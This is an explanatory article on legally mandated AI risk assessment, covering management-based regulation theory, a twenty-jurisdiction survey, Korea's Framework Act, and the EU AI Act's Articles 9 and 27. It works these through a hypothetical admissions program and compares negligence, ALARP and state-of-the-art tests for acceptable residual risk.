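# Mandatory AI risk assessment: what the law asks of developers, who supplies the methods, and whether it makes AI safer

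## What does it mean to make risk assessment a legal duty?

Mandatory AI risk assessment is a legal duty on companies that develop or use an AI system to work out what harm it could do, and how likely and serious that harm would be. Most versions also require them to address the risk. The European Union and South Korea have economy-wide laws of this kind in force, and Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had bills pending in the summer of 2026. The idea and much of its vocabulary come from older industries such as meat packing, chemicals and railways, where rules already required companies to study their own dangers and plan against them.

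A garden pond can illustrate the terms. A family with a pond is expecting friends with a two-year-old. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The child is unlikely to fall in during one afternoon, but a fall could be fatal, while a slip on the wet stones is more likely and much less serious. *Risk assessment* means listing such harms, estimating the probability and severity of each, and judging the result against an *acceptability criterion*, a rule the family set beforehand, such as that no small child should be able to reach the water without an adult. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" more narrowly, for identifying and analysing risks, but the family also needs the final judgement to decide whether to build a fence. *Risk management* is the whole cycle: assessing the risks,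 putting up the fence, and checking every spring that the latch still closes. *Residual risk* is the chance of an accident that remains, for example because somebody might prop the gate open.

### Three ways to regulate

A legislature that wants to keep small children out of ponds could order every owner to put up a fence of a given height with a self-closing gate. It could instead forbid any pond that a small child can get into, and let the owner choose between a fence and a steel grille. Or it could order every owner to write a plan for keeping children out of the water.

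*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the standard account of that last approach. It sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Technology-based regulation applies when the firm acts, and prescribes equipment or methods. Performance-based regulation applies to the output, and prescribes a result. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. The firm must identify hazards, decide how to reduce them, train its staff, monitor what happens and correct what goes wrong, but it chooses the measures itself.

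Their clearest example is food safety. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does little against bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to analyse their own processes under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant draws a flow chart of production, marks the points where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each, and writes down how often it will check the limit and what it will do if a reading breaches it. The department can inspect the plan and records and take its own samples.

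A law that requires a specific technology suits some firms badly and removes their reason to look for a better one. A law that requires a specific result leaves firms free to innovate, but only works if the government can measure the result at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer therefore argue that technology rules suit industries where firms are similar and their methods are stable, while performance rules suit industries where outputs are easy to measure. They see a strong theoretical case for requiring firms to plan when firms vary or change quickly and outputs are hard to measure.

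In practice, regulators combine these types of rule. The agriculture department, for example, added its own limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to the plants' plans. Rules about results are also less absolute than they look. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a firm that follows a regulator's guidance on compliance often only has to remedy failures going forward, so the duty becomes one of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

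AI meets both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions. One statute may have to cover a program that ranks job applicants, another that reads X-rays and a general-purpose chatbot, and the techniques behind them can change before the bill passes. The harms are also hard to measure. Bias in hiring shows up only across many decisions, and legislators don't want to wait for a biological attack to measure its harm. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), drawing on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, adds that complex and opaque systems make causation hard to prove in court. This makes lawsuits difficult and costly, which strengthens the case for rules that apply before harm occurs. The developer has the engineers, the training data and the test results, so it can usually find a danger more cheaply than a ministry can. The EU's AI Act follows this logic for its high-risk systems. Article 9, as *Regulating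 AI Agents* (2026) quotes it, calls for a "continuous iterative process" of risk management over the system's whole life.

A firm that knows more than the regulator also has a reason to keep quiet, and Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of flexibility only "potential". In their simple model of the problem, *C* is the firm's cost of planning and *M* is its gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only after planning, so it decides whether to plan using the expected value, E(*M*). Without a legal duty to plan, it plans if E(*M*) is larger than *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* proves positive.

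Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that a study will reveal a change worth $1 million to it, and otherwise nothing. E(*M*) is $100,000, so the study is worth doing if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. E(*M*) drops to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not doing the study.

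A law that requires firms to act on their plans, but not to make them, can therefore leave everyone knowing less than before. Where a firm has no private reason to plan or to act, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common case, the government needs one penalty for failing to plan and another for planning and then doing nothing, and it has to be able to detect both failures. Their example is contaminated meat, which investigators can seldom trace to a particular plant. Harm from AI can be hard to trace in much the same way. For example, a rejected applicant has little chance of telling whether the cause was a biased filter or a strong field of rivals.

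### Four duties under one name

People use "mandatory risk assessment" for four different duties, and a firm can fulfil one while neglecting the rest.

A duty to *assess* requires the firm to do the study. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires little more than that. Firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must trace them through the plant, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. They don't have to carry out the plan, and the public never sees it. The theory is that a manager who has done the study will find worthwhile savings.

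A duty to *reduce risk to a standard* requires the firm to change something, and the strength of the duty depends on the standard. A meat plant, for example, must stay within the limits in its plan, but it sets those limits itself, except for the department's limits on bacteria.

A duty to *publish* requires a firm to tell outsiders what it found or promised. A law can impose this duty with hardly any duty to investigate. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a draft under which a business offering AI for sensitive uses had to post the key contents of its risk management plan online, but only had to "endeavor" to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

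A duty to *prove safety before release* puts the burden of proof on the developer. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator before it sells a medicine, so weak evidence keeps the medicine off the market. Under a duty only to assess risk, a company may record that its evidence is weak and still sell the product. American meat plants do not need advance approval of their food safety plans, although inspectors can fault them later.

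How much any of these duties demands depends on who chooses the method, who sets the acceptable level of risk, and who checks the work. Laws differ widely in how closely they specify the method. Massachusetts requires "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify options. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Coglianese and Lazer argue that inspectors cannot enforce a vague rule without being arbitrary, and that a very detailed rule removes the flexibility that justified the approach.

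### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Many governments have written about assessing AI risks, but few legally require the companies that build the models to do it. The best count so far is in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from August. It covers nineteen countries and the EU, none of which is home to a frontier developer, so it leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched gazettes, statutes, official guidance, strategies and bills, and accepted no summaries or news reports as sources. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding.

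The search found 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions on general-purpose AI, the broad models that underlie chatbots and many other products. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. For risk assessment, the researchers counted a provision only if it dealt with dangers that could plausibly disrupt a whole sector or lead to a serious incident, so a rule about checking one employer's hiring tool would not count.

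Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one such provision, but only four (Korea, Brazil, Australia and the EU) have one in binding law. The Brazilian rules bind courts and the distributors of synthetic campaign material, and the Australian one binds suppliers of internet services, so only the EU and Korea have a law in force that requires model developers across the economy to assess these risks. Elsewhere, governments mostly assign the task to themselves. Public authorities are responsible for 46 percent of the provisions, and the United Kingdom accounts for a third of those. Fewer than a third of all the provisions apply before a model is released.

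These figures describe only what the texts say, and a country with no binding AI law may still put a good deal of pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Schwab and colleagues also acknowledge that the EU leads partly because they took some of their categories from the AI Act.

Korea's law shows that even a binding duty may cover little at first. The Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and puts risk duties on two groups, one of which is operators of "high-impact" AI. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines this as AI that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields, including drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans. These operators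 need risk management plans, human oversight and records, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

The other group is operators of very large models. A model falls under Korea's rule only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could broadly affect fundamental rights. The EU presumes "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, though the developer can contest this. A model between the two figures is therefore normally subject to the EU's duties but not Korea's. According to Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*, Article 32 of the Korean law requires the operators it covers to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and to run a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

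*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met these criteria. Officials also said that no domestic service yet counted as high-impact. They promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or penalties. The International Trade Administration notes an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life. After the grace period, a firm that ignores a corrective order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, which is trivial for a company able to train a model of that size. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the penalty for not planning is close to zero, so the duty will mainly influence firms that already had some reason to comply.

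It is also unclear whom the act covers. In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won told a seminar in Seoul that a bank which builds its own AI to judge loan applications might argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the act. Kang wanted the rules to exclude that reading, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, a ZDNet Korea news report. Kang was equally unsure how the act treats insurance pricing, or a score that an employee consults before making the decision.

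Korea is unusual in requiring operators of the largest models to submit their risk assessment results to the science minister. Among the risk assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected, fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the outcome with a named authority, and 65 percent expressly do not. Outside scrutiny is also limited for evaluation, meaning tests of what a model does and checks on what its developer claims. Of 136 such provisions, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering both. Only six are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in Korea, although the paper's abstract mentions only the EU's. Most provisions name a type of test without stating what result would count as a failure. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the European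 AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

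## What must the provider of a high-risk AI system do under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act gives most of its risk duties to the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The *deployer*, which uses the system, has fewer duties. These duties mainly concern *high-risk* systems. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. A provider can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment before it sells the system, and national authorities can ask to see it.

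Article 9 requires providers to manage risk. Its ten paragraphs will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the text, includes the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act, none of which changed this article.

In an invented example, a company sells a public university a program that reads applications and recommends which ones to reject. Every year 2,000 qualified people apply to the university. "Qualified" means that two experienced admissions officers would offer the person a place after reading the whole file.

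### Identifying and estimating the risks

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to set up, run, document and maintain a risk management system. Paragraph 2 describes this system as a continuous process with four steps.

The provider starts by identifying and analysing the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when a customer uses the system for its intended purpose. The provider therefore has to write down that purpose. For an admissions program, it might write that the program recommends which undergraduate applicants to reject and that university staff make the final decision. The provider then lists the risks. The program could recommend rejecting qualified applicants, which could affect their access to education. It could make this mistake more often with some groups than with others, which may be discrimination. It could also leak personal data.

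Next, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour. The company runs the program on old applications that admissions officers have re-read and finds that it rejects 4 percent of the qualified applicants, so it enters 80 wrongly rejected people a year for this university. It also has to describe how serious a wrongful rejection is. Some of the 80 will get an equally good place elsewhere, while others will lose a year or give up on university. As a foreseeable misuse, the company might write that an overworked admissions office could stop reading the recommendations and let the program send out the rejections.

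After the sale, the provider must evaluate any other risks that show up in the data it collects from customers. A university's ordinary records would be little help, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. The provider would have to plan an extra check, such as asking admissions officers to re-read a random sample of rejected files each year. The Commission was going to prescribe a form for these monitoring plans. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July, replaced the prescribed form with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

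Finally, the provider adopts measures against the risks. The wording of this step refers only to risks from the first step, which covers use for the intended purpose, so it omits the misuse risks identified in the second. Paragraph 5 mostly closes this gap by requiring the provider to reduce the risks it has found under any part of paragraph 2. Recital 65, an explanatory passage reprinted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 9*, adds that the provider should justify and document its significant decisions, so the company's file should record why it chose one remedy over another.

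### Risks outside the duty

Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the design or development of the system, or by supplying "adequate technical information". The limit makes sense, since a software company can't run its customers' organisations, but it leaves out a lot. The university might use the program as a reason to dismiss half its admissions staff. Twenty universities might buy the same program, so that an applicant it misjudges gets twenty rejections instead of one, and changes to a single product may do little about that. Article 9 also doesn't cover whether universities should use software for these decisions at all.

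Read literally, paragraph 3 even excludes a risk that nobody can reduce. If the company found that some applicants could fool the program in a way that no redesign or warning would prevent, it would not have to include that risk in its file. A court could avoid this result by reasoning that a provider can always eliminate a risk by narrowing the system's purpose or not selling it, but the text doesn't settle the point.

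### Reducing the risks and testing the result

Under paragraph 5, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, "in as far as technically feasible". For risks that it cannot eliminate, it must add controls, such as human review. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training, and consider how much their staff are likely to know. The provider therefore cannot use a warning in the manual in place of a feasible design change.

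Under design, the company records what it tried, such as adding training data or removing a variable that penalised gaps in schooling, and why it could not get below 4 percent. Under controls, it records that the program now passes borderline cases to an admissions officer, which cuts wrongful rejections from 80 to 40. Under information, it gives the university the error rates and warns against automatic rejections.

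Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how its measures interact with the Act's other requirements, which sometimes conflict. For instance, the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity or disabilities to check whether the errors affect some groups more than others, but collecting such data creates a privacy risk. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in July to replace and widen an earlier exception, allows this only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

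The company finds that 24 of the 40 wrongly rejected applicants belong to a group that makes up a fifth of all applicants. If the group also makes up a fifth of the qualified applicants, or 400 people, the system wrongly rejects 6 percent of them, compared with 1 percent of the other qualified applicants (16 of 1,600). A sixfold difference suggests a fault in the data or the design, so the company has to look for one before it relies on human review. If it finds nothing it can fix, it records the search.

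Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system before it goes on sale, and during development as appropriate, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. They also allow testing in real-world conditions, under separate rules. The provider must set its threshold in advance, so it cannot get a result of 4 percent and then set the limit at 5 percent. But it still chooses both the metric and the threshold, and if it had measured only the average error rate of 2 percent, it would have missed the 24 percent rate.

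Paragraph 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which matters here because many applicants are 17. Paragraph 10 lets a provider that already runs a risk management process under another EU law combine it with the one the AI Act requires.

The last entry in the company's file is the residual risk, which is that 40 qualified people are wrongly rejected each year, 24 of them from one group. Paragraph 5 requires that the risk remaining from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who decides this or how much risk is acceptable.

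### What the Act leaves providers to find

Article 9 does not list the risks specific to AI, so the company itself has to identify problems such as biased training data or reviewers who trust the program too much. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, a September 2026 study from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues tried to derive such a list from Articles 8 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems.

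They split the legal text into single obligations, using words such as "shall" and "may" as markers, and got 111 candidates. They then removed 24 that impose no duty on companies, such as permissions and tasks for the Commission. Nothing from Article 8 remained, because it only requires compliance with the articles that follow. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering sorted the remaining 87 into requirements that directly address an AI-specific risk, requirements to run a process, and requirements to produce a document. Votes counted for more when the rater was more confident.

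Only 27 of the 87 requirements (31 percent) directly address an AI-specific risk, and 25 of those are in the articles on data (11 of its 19 requirements), human oversight (8 of 12) and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (6 of 8). Another 40, including all 18 in Article 9, require a process, and the remaining 20 require a document.

The raters also named the risk behind each requirement they considered AI-specific, and two researchers merged the 107 resulting labels into 40 risk sources. Seventeen concern data, such as unrepresentative samples or wrong labels. Thirteen concern how people and AI systems interact, and ten are technical, such as an attacker poisoning the training data. The list would be useful to the admissions company. Unrepresentative data is an obvious possible cause of the 24, and *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, could cancel the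 benefit of the human review that halved the errors.

Requirements outside the 31 percent may also make systems safer. This scheme counts a requirement to test a system as "process", for example, and a good test may do more for safety than a general demand for robustness. Sorting the requirements took a lot of judgement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the raters was 0.61 for the AI-specific category, the lowest of the three, and one pair reached only 0.46. All four raters came from the same institution and had similar training, so lawyers might have sorted the requirements differently.

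Schnitzer and colleagues call their list a minimum, since Article 9 covers every foreseeable risk within its scope, including those that no other article mentions. They point out that the requirements do not explicitly mention emergent behaviour or *distribution shift*, where the world changes after training and the system's accuracy drops. They also count explainability as missing, although their own list includes outputs that people cannot interpret. The list is now slightly out of date, because three of the 40 sources, all about sensitive data, come from a paragraph that the July amendment moved to Article 4a.

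A provider may also be unable to investigate a risk it has thought of. Many companies build their products on a general-purpose model from another firm and know little about how that firm trained it. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for companies that build hiring systems. They concluded that such a company may struggle to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, although it remains legally responsible for the finished system. The admissions company would be in the same position.

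The Act requires the supplier and the provider to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the provider needs. In July the European Parliament and Council made breaches of this rule punishable by a fine.

### The deployer's separate assessment

Under Article 27, the university itself must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the requirement covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Other private deployers are exempt, so a supermarket chain that filters job applicants with AI need not do the assessment, even though a ministry using the same software must.

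The university must complete the assessment before first using the program. The university describes the admissions process in which it will use the program, how long and how often it will do so, which groups the program is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them, drawing on the provider's information. It also sets out how staff will oversee the program and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how applicants can complain. The university knows things the provider does not, such as how many admissions officers it has in the busiest month. If they can give each borderline file only two minutes, the provider's estimate that review halves the errors may not hold.

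In similar cases a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or on one from the provider, but it must update the information when circumstances change. It must also send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Article 27 has no equivalent of the rule that residual risk must be acceptable, so the university could tell the authority that it expects 24 wrongful rejections in one group and still use the system without breaching Article 27, though discrimination law would still apply.

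On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments that turns the list in Article 27 into questions. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it. To reduce duplication, the July amendment also lets them reuse relevant parts of any impact assessment that data protection law already requires of them.

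FRA (2025), a report from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which contributed to the template, found that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. The finding is based on interviews with providers, deployers and AI experts in Germany, Ireland and other countries. Interviews can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

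Harm to a right is difficult to grade. In May 2026 the Commission published *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert's advice for EU-funded researchers that is not official guidance on the Act. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. A university that used this method could not use a low risk to privacy to offset a high risk of discrimination.

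### Penalties and dates

A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving the authorities false or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1 percent. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures. In July, the European Parliament and Council extended that rule to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business category. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million used to face a maximum fine of €15 million for breaching its provider duties and now faces a maximum of €3 million, which is still far above the maximum in Korea.

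National authorities will do most of the enforcement, but the European AI Office will handle it for many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover if a company refuses, for example, to submit to an investigation. The penalties are less certain for deployers who skip the rights assessment required by Article 27. Article 99, which sets the maximum fines, covers most other deployer duties but does not list this one, so the penalty depends on national law unless the AI Office oversees the system.

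The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explained that the technical standards and guidance for providers were late, and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. Without these, companies would have had to guess how to comply, at a much higher cost. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

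The amendment also changed which products Article 9 will cover. AI in machinery will come under the machinery regulation instead, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into it by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does, so that providers can skip the overlapping parts of the Act.

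The Act is more lenient towards systems already on sale. If the admissions company lawfully sells its first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without complying with Article 9 until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which would probably include a program designed for public universities, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, the company has a reason to put off a redesign that might reduce the 24 wrongful rejections, because the redesign could require it to comply with all of Article 9.

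## How much remaining risk does the law accept, and who decides?

The admissions company's file ends with a remaining risk of 40 wrongful rejections a year, and the company may sell the program only if this risk "is judged to be acceptable". The EU's legislators could have set a numerical limit instead, but they would have needed one for every use the Act covers and for each kind of harm, since a tolerable error rate for admissions software can't be applied to a program that reads X-rays. They would also have had to say openly how many students they would allow to lose a place through a software error. In a 2000 paper on the precautionary principle, quoted in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023), the European Commission called judging acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility".

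A legislature that won't set a numerical limit on remaining risk can instead write a test for companies to apply. Lawyers and regulators already use several such tests, which can produce opposite results for the same program.

### Four tests for the same 40 rejections

Suppose the company could still improve the program by paying admissions officers to re-read thousands of old files every year and retraining the program on their decisions. This would cost €300,000 a year and prevent 30 of the 40 wrongful rejections, or €10,000 for each one prevented.

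The strictest test is to reduce risk *as far as possible*. Read literally, it doesn't let the company weigh cost, so the company must retrain. If a further measure would prevent five of the remaining ten rejections for €2 million, or €400,000 each, the company must take that measure too, and continue until it can find no other way to reduce the risk.

Negligence law compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. If *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss, it is negligent to leave out the precaution when

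*B* < *P* × *L*

Most precautions lower the probability of harm without removing it, so the relevant *P* is the size of the reduction. Retraining would cut a qualified applicant's chance of wrongful rejection from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, preventing 30 wrongful rejections among 2,000 qualified applicants. The company must therefore retrain if the average wrongful rejection does more than €10,000 of harm.

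Whether the company must retrain depends on how much the rejected applicants lose, which can only be guessed. If a third of them lose a year and €24,000 each in earnings, and the rest find an equally good place and lose nothing, the average loss is €8,000. Retraining would then prevent €240,000 of harm for €300,000, so the company may skip it. If half of them lose a year, the average loss rises to €12,000, retraining would prevent €360,000 of harm, and the company must do it.

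English safety law tilts the comparison towards safety. Employers must make risks *as low as reasonably practicable*, often shortened to ALARP. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which followed the death of a miner in an underground collapse. An employer may omit a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, which means it must act unless

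*B* > *k* × *P* × *L*

where *k* is greater than 1. There is no fixed value for *k*. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that allows a higher disproportion for greater risks. If *k* is 3, the company must retrain as long as the average loss is above about €3,300. An average loss of €8,000 excused the company under the negligence formula, but under ALARP the same figure obliges it to retrain.

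The *state of the art* test compares the company with the rest of its field. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed defining the term as "the developed stage of technical capability at a given time", according to EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database. Under that definition, the company must retrain, since any competent team could do it. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that in medical devices the term seems to mean something closer to current good practice in the industry. On that reading, the company must retrain every year at any price if all its rivals do, but it may stop at 40 if none of them does, even if retraining would cost only €3,000.

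The results of the tests that weigh financial cost also depend on how many customers the company includes. If the same retraining worked equally well at twenty universities of this size, it would prevent 600 wrongful rejections at a cost of €500 each, and both the negligence formula and ALARP would easily require it. Article 9 refers to the risk of the system, which suggests counting every customer. A supplier with few customers could then leave applicants exposed to a risk that a supplier with many would have to remove.

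### The precedent in medical devices

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The phrase came from EU law on medical devices, where manufacturers and regulators had already argued over its meaning. Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace that argument through ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices.

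The 2009 edition of the standard treated "as far as possible" as roughly the same as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Manufacturers could consider cost as long as they gave safety much more weight, and they commonly scored each risk and did nothing further about those that scored low. The Commission objected in 2010, so the 2012 European edition stated that manufacturers had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations".

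Two years later the industry group for notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk" before a product could go on sale. Commentators doubted that businesses would ever ignore cost. In 2020 a trade magazine advised manufacturers who wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". If the admissions company followed this advice, its official file would list the design changes it had made, and a separate file would record that it rejected retraining because of the €300,000 cost. An inspector who saw only the official file could not judge whether the saving was worth 30 wrongful rejections.

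According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, certifiers in practice came to accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risk as far as possible. A rule that seemed to allow no compromise was thus applied by comparing manufacturers with other firms. Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that "state of the art" is close to circular, because it isn't clear whether standards have to follow it or define it.

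This evidence is limited, consisting largely of an industry group's paper, a trade-magazine article and the websites of consultants and trainers. It shows that people who had to apply the strict test found it unclear, and that at least one publication recommended a way round it. It doesn't show whether devices became safer or more expensive after 2012. Some manufacturers may have made improvements that they would have rejected under ALARP.

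The current regulation on medical devices softens the rule by defining "as far as possible" as reducing risk without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. A surgeon's electric cutting tool, for instance, need not be so weak that it no longer cuts. The Commission left this definition out of its AI proposal, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino inferred that it wanted the narrow meaning.

### How the wording changed

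The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and any residual risk had to be "judged acceptable". The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, mostly tried to shorten the list of risks. Its 2022 draft covered only those most likely to occur when customers used the system as intended, and WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022) notes that the draft excluded risks from foreseeable misuse. The Council also limited the list to risks that the provider can reasonably address through design or technical information.

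In June 2023 the European Parliament moved further towards a standard of reasonableness. It proposed that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and reduced "as far as technically feasible", with "experts and external stakeholders" involved where relevant. Providers would also have weighed their safety measures against the system's potential benefits. Parliament made similar changes elsewhere in the Act. For example, the Commission had demanded training data "free of errors and complete", but Parliament asked for data checked for errors and "as complete as possible".

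The final text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, combines these drafts. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse after all. The text keeps the Council's limit on addressable risks and Parliament's "technically feasible", but drops the word "reasonably" before "judged", the weighing of benefits and the outside experts. The reference to the state of the art moved from Article 9 to Article 8, which applies to all the requirements for high-risk systems.

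It is unclear how much "technically feasible" differs from "as far as possible". Retraining is feasible, so read literally, the law requires the company to do it at any price. But Article 9 also calls for "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance" in implementing them, and the company could argue that €300,000 is out of balance for one university. The phrase "technically feasible" also applies only to design and development. For controls such as human review, the company need only take "adequate" measures "where appropriate". So if it could prevent the same 30 rejections by paying for more human readers, it would have a better argument for refusing because of the cost, even though the harm to applicants would be the same.

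### The case for reasonableness

Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing while the three institutions were negotiating, supported Parliament's approach. They argue that every company has to stop reducing risk somewhere, so a law that doesn't mention cost only hides how the company chose the stopping point. A reasonableness test would make the company give reasons for that choice. They draw on negligence law, where courts consider the likelihood and severity of the harm, the cost of precautions, and how those precautions would affect the usefulness of the activity. Courts rarely have reliable numbers, so they seldom use algebra and instead try to avoid an obvious mismatch between the risk and the effort to reduce it.

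Usefulness matters because a developer can often remove a risk by making the product useless. Governments could similarly prevent most road deaths with a speed limit of five kilometres an hour. The admissions company could prevent every wrongful rejection by making the program accept every applicant, but then the university would have no reason to buy it.

The same reasoning can also count against a product. Even after its provider has taken every feasible precaution, a system may still be too dangerous for the good it does. If admissions officers working without the program would wrongly reject 20 people a year, the program's 40 wrongful rejections would be hard to defend, however good its engineering. If the officers would wrongly reject 100, the program reduces wrongful rejections by 60. None of the four tests above includes this comparison by default.

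Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that weighing costs and benefits is difficult even for judges, and that an AI company has a commercial interest in resolving each doubt in its own favour. They also concede that the strict wording has symbolic value, because it signals that the EU will not tolerate reckless firms. They would therefore give safety more weight than cost, and they suggest ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise. They think it suits AI because the required effort can rise with the danger, and some AI risks are improbable but very grave. ALARP would matter most for frontier models, whose developers largely set their own risk thresholds.

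Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, concludes that the final Act already contains the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. Safety regulators often divide risks into three bands: intolerable, tolerable if the operator reduces them as far as is reasonably practicable, and broadly acceptable. Teichmann places the Act's banned practices, such as social scoring, in the first band and high-risk systems in the second, so a provider of a high-risk system must keep reducing risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate. On this reading, the company would have to retrain at an average loss of €8,000.

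That would be a sensible rule, but the text of the Act gives it only weak support. Article 9 doesn't mention gross disproportion, and the paper that Teichmann cites for ALARP is about investment risk. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", a phrase in Article 15, as equivalent to ALARP, but the Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices in 2010. Other scholars also disagree that the Act allows this kind of weighing. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the Act for lacking any analysis of risks against benefits.

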